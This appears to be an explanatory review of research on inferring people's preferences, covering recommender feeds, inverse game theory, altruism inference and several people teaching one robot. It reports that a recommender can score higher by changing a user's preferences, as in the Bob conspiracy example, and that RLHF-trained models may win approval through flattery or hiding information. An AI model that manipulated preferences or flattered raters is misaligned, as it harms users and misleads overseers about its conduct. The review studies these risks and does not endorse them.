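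Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the feed had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. These users' response to the reminders revealed their interest, so the feed showed them more. The random assignment makes the increase convincing, but the explanation is less certain because the reminders may also have created some of the interest. The experiment didn't test deliberate steering, but it shows how a system can learn to satisfy a preference that conflicts with another, such as the wish to sleep.

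### Whose judgement counts within one person

Shirali's model treats the deliberate side's values as the user's true interests. This is a choice about how to aggregate preferences, even though only one person is involved. If the feed instead added up both sides' preferences and measured the impulsive side's in minutes of viewing time, clips would score 28 and lectures 20. If it used hours, lectures would score about 10.2 and clips about 8.3. The user's behaviour doesn't show which unit is right.

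Counting only the deliberate side avoids this problem, and people may well prefer the result. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 6,488 people that compared recommendations based on their actual preferences with ones based on their ideal preferences. People clicked somewhat less on the recommendations based on ideal preferences, but felt better off and were more likely to think their time was well spent. This is good evidence that recommendations can get more clicks but leave people less satisfied. It is weaker evidence about which side's judgement should count, because people who assess their own time afterwards are probably using their deliberate side.

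Relying entirely on what people say they want also has problems. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that economists have often given more weight to choices, because people's statements may not predict what they do. It adds that platforms can combine statements with choices, and already ask users about individual items. A platform that combines them still has to decide how much weight to give each.

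What a person wants now can also conflict with what they wanted earlier. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would make her earlier request useless in exactly the situation she made it for.

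### Why a system may gain by changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on preference changes that the system causes, though preferences can also change for other reasons. They extend the Markov decision process so that the preference parameter θ can change at every step. The probability of the next state and the next θ depends on the current state, the current θ and the system's action. Since the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another, someone has to decide which θ to use when evaluating each step.

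A recommender that learns to maximise total engagement over time implicitly uses the preferences that the user has at each moment. Its objective is

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ),

where sₜ is the state, aₜ the system's action and θₜ the user's preferences at step t.

Carroll and colleagues show how this objective can go wrong. In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He strongly objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. After three exposures the total is +100, which is more than the system would get by leaving him alone. Better inference wouldn't help, because the system already knows Bob's preferences at every step. It scores higher by changing his preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

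They also proved a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the system can change the first to the second but not back. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon always causes the change.

Limiting the system to short-term planning prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement immediately but reduces users' trust later, so only a system that plans over a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

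Shirali's model leaves out this kind of influence, because it keeps the user's interests fixed throughout a session. In the lecture example, planning ahead protects her only if watching clips doesn't change how much she values lectures.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging what the system does:

| Standard | Preferences used to judge each step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Can reward changing them, as with Bob |
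| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the change |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in early views or make the later self unhappy |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | May permit little more than doing nothing |
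| Myopic | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Requires a contestable choice, and can still push the person away from that set |
| Unambiguous improvement | All those the person could come to have | May permit only doing nothing |

The final standard gives the system even more freedom to change people than the real-time one. A single exposure is enough to make manipulating Bob worthwhile, because he judges the step that converted him after he has become a believer. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to RLHF, in which people judge a language model's answer after reading it. The model may then learn to win their approval through flattery or by hiding information.

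The initial standard, which judges every step by the person's original preferences, also has problems, though it seems safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, at a loss of 10 per step by his new preferences. The initial standard therefore doesn't stop the system from changing a person's preferences.

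The last standard in the table is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the allowed policies, it selects one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. In effect, each possible self has a veto, and Bob's original self would veto the conspiracy theories, so the system has to leave him alone.

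This standard, like the two that refer to the natural course of preferences, depends on knowing what would happen if the system did nothing. Doing nothing is hard to define for a feed, since it could mean showing a blank screen, a list sorted by date or the previous feed.

The scores also can't show whether a change is good. If the videos were about classical music, which Bob disliked at first and then grew to love, the scores could be the same. Many people would be glad that the system had kept showing him the videos.

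## Players with interests of their own

When a system observes several people who affect each other and have their own interests, it has to infer all of their reward functions at once. To interpret one person's choice, it also has to consider what she expected the others to do. For example, a driver who stops at a narrow bridge may be in no hurry, or she may expect the driver on the far side to keep coming.

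Game theory usually starts from the players' payoffs, which are their rewards for each combination of actions, and predicts what they will do. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) defines inverse game theory as the task of finding payoffs that would make the observed strategies an equilibrium.

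### Different games with the same behaviour

Suppose Ann and Ben approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends every morning. Each can go or wait, and each goes on a quarter of mornings, independently of the other. If this is an exact equilibrium, going and waiting must be worth the same to Ann on average, because otherwise she would gain by always choosing the better one. Writing U(go, wait) for her payoff when she goes and Ben waits, this means

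1/4 × [U(go, go) − U(wait, go)] + 3/4 × [U(go, wait) − U(wait, wait)] = 0.

This is a single equation with four unknown payoffs, so it has many solutions. Five of them are:

| What Ann might want | Both go | Only Ann goes | Only Ben goes | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To cross without a clash | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with twice as much at stake | −6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| To cross without a clash, and for Ben to go | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
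| To clash with Ben | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row fits any behaviour, just as an all-zero reward function does for a single person. The fourth row reverses the signs of the first. Reversing the signs of a single person's rewards can also fit her behaviour, but only if she tends to act against her own wishes, whereas Ann is perfectly rational in every row.

These differences don't affect predictions of how often Ann will go, but they do affect what would help her. A traffic controller who wanted to please Ann would send her first if the first row were true and Ben first if the third row were true.

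Researchers can narrow the set by assuming that the payoffs depend on a few unknown parameters. Goktas and colleagues developed efficient algorithms for fitting such parameters and used them to predict prices in Spanish electricity markets more accurately than ARIMA, a widely used forecasting method. This is encouraging evidence from real data, but it tests the predictions and not the inferred payoffs.

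Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) state in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* that a model can predict perfectly and still have the wrong parameters. Their method is for noisy data, where no sensible payoffs make the observations an exact equilibrium. It adds up how much each player could have gained by acting differently and chooses the parameters that make this total smallest. All-zero payoffs would always make the total zero, so they rule them out, for example by requiring the parameters to add up to 1. In a simulated market with 20 firms, the method stayed accurate when the data were noisy, while an established method produced degenerate estimates.

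### How many observations the payoff set requires

Another approach is to keep every set of payoffs that fits the observed actions and choose among them later. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, ICML, 2026) works out how much data this takes. In its setting, two players have n actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. A learner sees their actions over many independent rounds, while their strategies stay the same, and must estimate the full set of payoffs that fit.

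The estimate counts as accurate if every payoff table in the estimated set is within ε of some table in the true set, and vice versa. Two tables are within ε of each other if no entry differs by more than ε. The learner must produce an accurate estimate with probability at least 1 − δ.

For exact equilibria, any number of observations may be too few. Suppose Ben always waits. If Ann always goes, going must be worth at least as much to her as waiting. If she waits on one morning in a million, the two must be worth exactly the same. A payoff of 1 for going and −1 for waiting fits the first case, but the nearest payoffs that fit the second are 0 and 0. The two sets of possible payoffs are therefore far apart, although years of observations would probably look identical in both cases. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem, because Ann might wait even more rarely.

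Barbara and colleagues consider two ways around this. One is to assume that any action a player ever takes has at least some minimum probability π. The number of observations required is then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The first term is for discovering which actions the players use. If π is 1%, for example, a particular action with that probability has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 observations. The second term is for estimating how often they use each action, and halving ε quadruples it.

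The other way is to assume only an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than α by changing strategy. If Ben always waits and Ann waits with probability π, she could gain π × D by always going, where D is how much more going is worth to her. So D can be at most α/π. If α = 0.01 and Ann waits on 0.1% of mornings, this limit is 10, which doesn't restrict her payoffs because D can't exceed 2 anyway.

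But actions that are about as rare as α still cause trouble. If Ann waits on 0.5% of mornings, D can be as large as 2, and if she waits on 1%, it can be at most 1. The learner has to tell these frequencies apart, which takes many observations because both are so low. The number required is proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε² × α)

when ε is small. If the learner assumes that players are ten times closer to an exact equilibrium, it needs ten times as much data.

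In both cases, Barbara and colleagues proved that no method can beat these rates and that a simple one achieves them. It counts how often each player takes each action and returns all the payoffs that would make those frequencies an equilibrium. However, more observations only make the estimate of the set more accurate, and all five explanations of Ann's behaviour, scaled to fit between −1 and 1, would remain in it even after unlimited observations.

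### The Boltzmann model for every player at once

People don't respond perfectly to each other, and a model that allows for this can rule out some explanations of their behaviour. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player follows the Boltzmann model. The value of an action is the player's expected payoff from it, given the probabilities of the other players' actions. Those probabilities come from the same formula, so the equations for all players must hold at the same time.

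Suppose both drivers have the payoffs in the first row of the table. If Ben goes with probability q, Ann's expected payoff is −3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 4q higher if she goes than if she waits. With β = 1, the equations hold when each driver goes with probability 0.376. Going is then worth about 0.5 less than waiting, and the Boltzmann formula gives a probability of 0.376 for that difference.

The model can give more than one prediction for the same game. With β = 5, this game has three quantal response equilibria. In one, both drivers go about 29% of the time. In each of the other two, one driver nearly always goes and the other almost never does. The equilibrium is always unique in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

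Taking logarithms in the Boltzmann formula gives an equation for the difference between Ann's expected payoffs, U(go) and U(wait):

log [P(go) / P(wait)] = β × [U(go) − U(wait)].

We can now work out the size of the difference in expected payoff from the observed frequencies, though only in units of 1/β. If Ann and Ben each go 37.6% of the time, Ann can't be indifferent to everything, because she would then go half the time. She can't have the payoffs in the fourth row either, because someone who wanted a clash would go 62.4% of the time. But the third row still fits, because Ann's wish for Ben to go adds the same amount to the expected payoff of both her actions and so doesn't affect her choice.

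The equation also leaves too many unknowns, because it combines what Ann gains by going when Ben goes with what she gains by going when he waits, and doesn't determine either separately. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) deals with this by studying zero-sum games in which the payoffs are a linear function of unknown parameters. In some games this gives enough equations to identify the parameters, and in others it narrows them to a set of possible values.

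The second row is also possible if β is 0.5 instead of 1, because behaviour still can't separate β from the size of the payoffs. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates the two together by assuming that the overall size of the payoff parameters is known. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimates are all wrong by the same factor, but their ratios are still right, which may be enough to predict behaviour.

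In simulated games, their errors fell in proportion to 1/√N with N observations, which is the best possible rate. The guarantee again excludes very rare actions, this time because of the logarithm. In 1,000 rounds, a player might take an action with a probability of 0.1% once, twice or never. Taking it twice instead of once changes the estimated payoff difference by about 0.7/β, and never taking it makes the estimate infinite.

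### How well these models predict people

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, tested models of this kind on real people. They recruited 4,900 people, and the 4,673 who completed the experiment each played 20 different games, making 93,460 choices in total. In each game, two players chose between two actions, and a table showed what both would earn. There were 2,416 games, counting each table once from each player's side. Participants faced a new partner every time and saw no results until the end, so the data show how people play a game for the first time.

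The researchers compared each model with a neural network trained on the same choices. A score of 0% means the model predicted no better than chance, and 100% means it predicted as well as the network. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, while a model with noisy choices, limited reasoning and risk aversion scored 82%.

That model uses the same formula as quantal response equilibrium, but its players reason only a fixed number of steps ahead, much like the players in the block game. A level-1 player responds noisily to an opponent who chooses at random, and a level-2 player responds noisily to a level-1 player. The 82% is therefore good evidence for noisy responses, but not for the assumption that players have correct expectations about each other.

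Assuming the wrong model of the drivers can lead an assistant to infer the wrong payoffs. With the payoffs in the first row and β = 1, level-1 drivers go 27% of the time and level-2 drivers 48%, compared with 38% in quantal response equilibrium. Suppose both drivers are level-1, but an assistant assumes quantal response equilibrium. Even if it knows β and that crossing alone is worth 1, it will infer that a clash gives each driver a payoff of about −6.4, when the true payoff is −3.

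Zhu and colleagues also found that people choose more reliably in some games than in others. The score rose to 96% when a neural network set separate noise levels for each game, both for players' choices and for their expectations of others. People were noisier in games that required more steps of reasoning or more difficult trade-offs. The researchers combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 1,008 new participants and 500 new games. In more complex games, people took longer and felt less sure of their choices, although both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). An assistant that used the same β for every game could mistake confusion in a hard game for a weak preference.

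Some of this apparent noise may reflect a concern for fairness. The models assume that players care only about their own earnings, and one of the features in the index is inequality between the two players' payoffs. If a player gave up a few points to avoid an unfair result, the models would count the choice as a mistake. The experiment also can't show how well a system would infer unknown payoffs, because the researchers set the payoffs themselves.

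### Learning more by paying the players

The methods so far only observe players, but a system that can also change the game can learn more. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system that watches people repeat a game, pays them for particular actions and sends them private signals. It is given each player's possible actions, but the only information it has about their payoffs is that they lie between 0 and 1.

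The players only have to learn from experience well enough to have no regret in the long run, meaning that after T rounds, a player's total reward is at most a constant times √T below what her best single action would have earned. The same must hold for the rounds in which she received any particular signal. The players don't have to be in equilibrium or know their own payoffs at first.

Suppose a driver chooses between two routes that are worth 0.8 and 0.2 to her. Raising the payment for the worse route until she switches may not measure the difference accurately, because someone who learns from experience may take a long time to respond to a new payment. If she has done better than she would have by always taking the same route, she can even ignore the payments for many rounds without breaking the no-regret condition.

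Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the system adjust the payments in response to her choices. It starts by paying 1 for each route. Whenever she takes a route, it pays slightly less for that route and slightly more for the other, so that the two payments always add up to 2. When it pays 0.7 for the first route and 1.3 for the second, both give her a total of 1.5. If the payment for the first route falls further, she will eventually favour the second, which pushes the payments back. Over time, the average payments approach 0.7 and 1.3, and the difference of 0.6 is how much more she values the first route.

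With several players, the system studies one at a time. It signals to each of the others which action to take and pays each one 2 for obeying, which is more than they could gain by refusing. It then adjusts the payments for the player it is studying until it has learned her payoffs against that combination of actions. It repeats this for every player and every combination. The signals also let players treat each phase as a new situation, so what they earned earlier doesn't delay their response.

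The method learns the payoffs to within ε in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² and to some power of M, the number of possible combinations of actions. M grows quickly with the number of players, and ten players with two actions each already have 1,024 combinations. Any method needs at least roughly n × M rounds for n players, or about 10,000 in this example, and the system has to keep paying throughout.

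Payments solve the problem of scale, because they measure payoffs in money whatever the value of β. But they don't reveal whether Ann wants Ben to go, because that part of her payoff depends only on what Ben does and so never affects which of her own actions is better. Zhang and colleagues show that no method can recover this kind of term from behaviour in a game like this.

They aren't needed for steering, the main use Zhang and colleagues have in mind. Once the system has inferred the payoffs, it can calculate which signals and payments will lead the players to its target outcome. At the bridge, it could tell one driver to go and the other to wait. Drivers with the payoffs in the first row would obey without payment. Drivers who wanted a clash would need to be paid 3 for waiting and 1 for going, plus a little extra to allow for errors in the estimates.

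The system's average result, after subtracting what it pays, is guaranteed to approach the best that any such plan could achieve. The shortfall shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4) times a factor that depends on the size of the game. Even a system that knew all the payoffs from the start couldn't do better than that plan in the long run.

This is a strong theoretical result with a demanding assumption. The no-regret condition covers many ways of learning, but the guarantee wouldn't cover a driver who realised that her choices determined later payments and accepted a loss now to earn more later. The payoffs also have to stay the same throughout. The outcome is the one the system prefers, so a city could use the method to reduce traffic and a company could use it to increase tolls.

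### A taste for helping or concern for the partner

Ann's wish for Ben to go is a preference about someone else's result. It stayed hidden because nothing she did could affect whether he went. In a longer game, her actions can change what he is able to do next, so this preference can influence her behaviour, but it is then difficult to distinguish from her other preferences.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by giving each player an intrinsic reward function r and an altruism level λ. In a group of n players, player i acts to maximise

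Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ rₖ,

where the sum runs over the other players. Someone with λ = 0 is selfish. Someone with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward the same weight as her own, and a negative λ means that she prefers them to do badly. If everyone's λ is −1, the game is zero-sum. If everyone's λ is n − 1, they all maximise the same total, as in an assistance game.

Suppose Ann is cooking with Ben and can hand him an onion, which lets him earn 1 more, or carry on chopping. Let t be how much Ann enjoys handing things over for its own sake. Helping is then worth t + λ × 1 more to her than chopping. If she helps 62% of the time and β is 1, this sum must be about 0.5. She may like the act itself, care about Ben, or like the act enough to help him despite disliking him.

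Now suppose she also works with Cara, who would earn only 0.2 more from an onion. The three explanations predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | t | λ | Helps Ben | Helps Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys handing things over | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 62% |
| Cares about her partner | 0 | 0.5 | 62% | 52% |
| Enjoys it, but wants her partner to do badly | 1 | −0.5 | 62% | 71% |

We can therefore distinguish Ann's taste for the act from her concern for her partners by watching her with both of them. This works only because Ben and Cara benefit by different amounts. If an onion were worth 1 to each of them, Ann would treat them the same way under all three explanations.

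The example assumes that the observer already knows what Ben and Cara gain. In the full problem, their rewards are hidden too, so the observer has to see each of them with different partners as well. Another ambiguity remains even when everyone's altruism is known. If Ann received a bonus on reaching the stove and lost it on leaving, with an adjustment for discounting, her incentives would stay the same. An observer who watches only one group can't rule out such bonuses. With a different partner, Ann's actions lead to different situations, so most bonuses that fit her behaviour in one group won't fit her behaviour in the other.

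Villin and Dimitrakakis turn this into an exact condition. For each of a player's actions, they combine the probabilities of moving between states in each of two groups into a single matrix. The condition is that this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Roughly, the other players must behave differently enough in the two groups that no hidden bonuses could fit both.

The theorem covers n + 1 people who play in groups of n, where the observer sees each person in two groups. If the condition holds for everyone, their behaviour determines each λ exactly and each intrinsic reward function up to a constant. Three groups can be enough, which for a two-player game means watching three people in all three possible pairs.

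The theorem assumes that each group plays a quantal response equilibrium with a known β, that people know each other's rewards, and that each person's λ stays the same whoever they are with. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in practice, so they recommend observing several groups and using Bayesian inference.

They propose two ways to do this. The direct method computes the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and calculates how likely the observed actions would be, which takes a lot of computation. The other method avoids computing an equilibrium. It first estimates how the players behave, then favours rewards under which that behaviour is close to what the Boltzmann model would predict.

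In randomly generated three-player games with simulated players, the second method had an altruism error of 0.352 when it saw one group and 0.024 when it saw four, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The number of groups mattered less for the direct method, which had an error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. The simulated players were in quantal response equilibrium, as the direct method assumes, and this correct assumption may have made up for much of the missing information. The direct method was less reliable in four-player games.

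### Antisocial chefs in Overcooked

Villin and Dimitrakakis then tested whether their method could produce a helpful partner for people who don't get on. They used a small kitchen based on Overcooked, with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs. One chef was intrinsically rewarded for delivering food, another for cooking it, and the third for both. All had altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so they were selfish or slightly hostile. They could help by passing ingredients or get in each other's way, for example by blocking the pot.

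Each inference method received 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs. An AI system then replaced one chef in the first pair. Its objective was the estimated reward of the chef it replaced, plus λ_AI times the estimated reward of its partner. The researchers varied λ_AI from −8 to 8, which should have made the AI range from very hostile to very helpful. The remaining chef acted selfishly, according to its true reward.

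They compared each AI with one that knew the true rewards. The last column below gives the difference this made to the partner's results, averaged over all levels of λ_AI:

| Method | Recordings from | Altruism error | Reward error | Partner's result error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step Bayesian method | Three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step Bayesian method | One pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
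| MAMQL, an earlier method | One pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the recorded behaviour | – | – | – | 0.548 |

With recordings from three pairs, the AI became more helpful as λ_AI increased, almost exactly as it would have if it had known the true rewards, even though none of the chefs it had learned from was helpful. With MAMQL, increasing λ_AI did not improve the partner's results and sometimes made them worse. Designers who used MAMQL's estimates to build a more cooperative AI could therefore end up with one that acted against its partner.

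Suppose a chef blocks the pot to annoy a colleague, and the system infers that he enjoys standing there. An AI meant to help him may then keep out of his way at the pot, when he actually wants to get food cooked and delivered. The AI becomes less useful as it gives more weight to this supposed preference.

The first two rows of the table show the same method with the same amount of data, so the large difference between them is good evidence that seeing several pairs matters. The comparison with MAMQL is less clear because Villin and Dimitrakakis did not adapt MAMQL to learn from more than one group.

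All of these tests used simulated chefs rather than people, and the chefs followed the altruism formula with the same λ for every partner. Real people are often kinder to friends. Suppose an onion is worth 1 to both Ben and Cara, but Ann likes Ben and is indifferent to Cara. She will help Ben more often, and a method that assumes a single λ may estimate that onions are worth less to Cara than to Ben. An AI that relied on this estimate would also help Cara less.

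## Several people teaching one robot

A robot that works for several people has to choose one course of action for all of them, even if they want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to this situation. The game has one robot and N people, each with a reward function that only she knows. The robot tries to maximise a social welfare function, usually the sum of everyone's rewards, but each person tries to maximise only her own reward. Since the players no longer share a reward, a person may gain by misleading the robot about what she wants.

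Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) followed this with a second paper, subtitled *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*. Both papers focus on two-phase games. People first do the task themselves while the robot watches. The robot then infers what they want, as in IRL, and does the task in the way it expects will produce the highest total reward.

### Why people's choices don't determine the total

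Suppose Ann and Ben each plant a garden bed, and a robot then plants a third bed that they share. It can plant vegetables, flowers or a lawn:

| | Vegetables | Flowers | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's reward | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben's reward | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | **11** | 10 | 9 |
| Total if Ben's rewards are ten times as large | 56 | 73 | **81** |
| Total if each person's rewards add up to 1 | **0.85** | 0.65 | 0.50 |
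| Total if each person's worst option is 0 and best is 1 | 1.00 | **1.07** | 1.00 |

Ben's choices don't reveal how large his rewards are, just as Cara's didn't in the example of the three diners. Multiplying all of Ben's rewards by ten changes the option with the highest total from vegetables to lawn.

A well-known argument for adding rewards up anyway relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains. If the people and the AI system all maximise expected utility, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever all the people do, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and multiplying Ben's rewards by ten has the same effect as giving him ten times the weight.

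One way to choose the weights is normalisation, which rescales everyone's rewards to a common standard before adding them. In part of their analysis, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards for all the options add up to 1. In the garden example, this selects vegetables. Multiplying all of one person's rewards by a positive number doesn't affect the result, but adding a constant to them can. If all of Ben's rewards were 5 lower, his choices would be the same, but his normalised rewards would be 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and vegetables would have the lowest total.

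Setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1 solves both problems, and in the garden example it selects flowers. But the result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the robot could also cover the bed with concrete, which is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben. Concrete becomes Ben's worst option, so the values of his other options move closer to 1, and vegetables win again.

Both methods also assume that everyone has about the same amount at stake. Ann and Ben get equal weight even if Ann needs the vegetables to eat and Ben just finds a lawn tidier. That may be a reasonable way to treat people equally, but it is a decision about fairness, not something the robot learned from them.

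The problem remains even if each person has their own AI agent. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses agents that have exactly the same preferences as the people they represent, make no mistakes and cooperate perfectly. These agents reach an outcome that can't be improved for one person without making it worse for another. But it may not give the people the highest total reward, unless the sizes of the agents' rewards are in the same proportion to one another as those of the people's rewards.

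Another option is to avoid comparing the sizes of rewards. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, adapted voting rules to choose among a robot's possible policies. Under one of their rules, a policy's score for each person is the share of all possible policies that she likes no better than it, and the rule picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. They proved that there is always a policy that scores at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone.

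Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on simulated people who each cared about different warehouses, where a single inspector could visit at most one warehouse at a time. With five people and one warehouse each, maximising the sum nearly ignored one of them. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for the sum, 0.29 for the minimum and 0.02 for the rule based on shares. These figures partly reflect how they measured success. They deliberately gave people rewards of very different sizes, then rescaled everyone's results to run from 0 to 1, which favours rules that ignore the original sizes.

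### Why demonstrators exaggerate

Even if everyone agrees on how to compare rewards, people may not show the robot what they really want. Suppose the robot can mix flowers and vegetables in the shared bed. Ann wants flowers in 20% of it and Ben wants them in 60%. The robot averages what they show it, so if both are honest, it plants flowers in 40% of the bed.

Ben can do better if he knows that Ann will show 0.2. He needs to show a share x for which (x + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, which gives x = 1.0. So he fills his own bed with flowers, and the robot plants exactly the mixture he wants.

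With N people, the demonstration that would get Ben his way is

N × (what he wants) − (the total of what the others show).

If two other people each showed 0.2, he would have to show 3 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.4, which is impossible. He would still fill his bed with flowers, but the robot would plant only about 47% flowers. As the group grows, each person has less influence over the average and so has a reason to exaggerate more.

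Ann can exaggerate too. If Ben fills his bed with flowers, her best reply is to plant none, and Ben's best reply to that is still to fill his bed. The robot then plants 50%, which is closer to what Ben wants and further from what Ann wants than the honest result. It has also learned very little, because many other pairs of people would have planted the same two beds.

Maximum entropy IRL, a standard method, does something similar to averaging. It assumes that people choose whole sequences of actions according to the Boltzmann model, and that rewards are a weighted sum of features, such as the number of flowers planted. Fickinger and colleagues pooled everyone's demonstrations and used this method to find the single set of weights that made the pooled demonstrations most likely. A Boltzmann person with those weights would produce, on average, the same features as the demonstrations. The method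 doesn't estimate each person's reward separately, so it is only a rough way to maximise the sum of those rewards.

In a larger task, a person can't plan the exaggeration so easily, because she has to produce the target features through a sequence of possible moves. Fickinger and colleagues calculate a demonstration in these steps:

1. Find the features of the policy that would be best for this person, and use the formula above to get the target.
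2. Describe each possible way of acting by the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each time.
3. Require these probabilities to fit together, so that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of having just moved there.
4. Among the descriptions that meet this requirement, find the one with features closest to the target, measured by squared distance.
5. Convert the result back into actions.

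The requirements are linear and the distance is quadratic, so a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the task. Fickinger and colleagues therefore conclude that computational difficulty doesn't prevent cheating here, though researchers sometimes hope it will make a procedure safe in practice.

However, the method finds only an approximately best response. It treats an error in a feature the person cares about the same as an error in one she doesn't. It also requires her to know what the others will show, which real people would often have to guess.

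One simulated example used a grid of 5 × 6 squares with three features, and each demonstration lasted 40 steps. Two people taught the robot, and the second gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second person did best to demonstrate honestly. When the first person cared only about the third feature, which was worth nothing to the second, an honest demonstration was no longer best. The second person's best demonstration therefore depended on what the first person cared about. The example is small and the people are simulated, but it is enough to show that this way of learning is open to manipulation.

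### Gibbard's theorem

A better inference method can't solve this problem in general. A decision procedure is straightforward if every participant has a best strategy whatever the others do. In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a procedure has at least three possible outcomes, involves no chance and has to work for all possible preferences, it can be straightforward only if one person dictates the outcome.

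Gibbard proved in 1978 that, under a technical condition on the strategies, straightforward procedures that use chance are lotteries over two kinds of procedure. One kind has only two possible outcomes, and the other lets one person alone determine the outcome or the odds of each outcome.

Fickinger and colleagues point out that teaching a robot by demonstration is a procedure of this type, because each demonstration works like a vote and the robot ends up choosing an action or a lottery over actions. The theorem therefore applies to every inference method and every social welfare function, as long as people care only about what the robot does afterwards. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later applied the same theorem to people who rate a language model's answers.

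Choosing one person at random and copying her demonstration is straightforward. Ann and Ben would both plant what they wanted, and the robot would plant 20% or 60% flowers with equal probability. But it would never choose a compromise, even if both preferred one to the gamble.

The theorem also allows exceptions when preferences have a known structure. If everyone has an ideal share of flowers and is less happy the further the planted share is from it, the robot can plant the median of the shares people show. With ideals of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the median is 0.4. The person who wants 0.6 can't raise it by showing 1.0, and showing less than 0.4 would only lower it. Fickinger and colleagues don't rely on this exception because rewards in real tasks often have several peaks. Someone might want a bed of all flowers or all vegetables but dislike any mixture. They also rule out payments between the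 robot and the people, which economists often use to encourage honesty.

The paper's real example of manipulation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from what users wrote to it, and within a day a group of pranksters had taught it to post racist comments by sending it extreme messages in large numbers. Ben also showed extremes with his flowers, but sending many messages is a different problem, closer to voting more than once.

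### When a demonstration costs something

In the garden, Ben's exaggeration was free only because we ignored his own bed. If he has to live with it, filling it with flowers costs him something. Fickinger and colleagues use this to get around Gibbard's theorem. Let w be how much weight a person gives to the rewards from her own demonstration, compared with those from the robot's later work. (Their second paper writes β for this weight.) She then chooses her demonstration to maximise

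w × (her reward from the demonstration) + (her expected reward from what the robot does).

A situation is called collegial when people get enough of their rewards through their own actions. In the simplest case, w is the number of times a person does the task for each time the robot does it.

Suppose Ben's loss on each bed is the square of the difference between its share of flowers and 0.6, and Ann still shows 0.2. His best demonstration is then

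x = (1.2w + 0.5) / (2w + 0.5).

This gives 1.0 with w = 0, as before, 0.68 with w = 1, and 0.61 with w = 10. He always exaggerates a little, because a small step away from 0.6 does him almost no harm, but even a modest weight removes most of the exaggeration.

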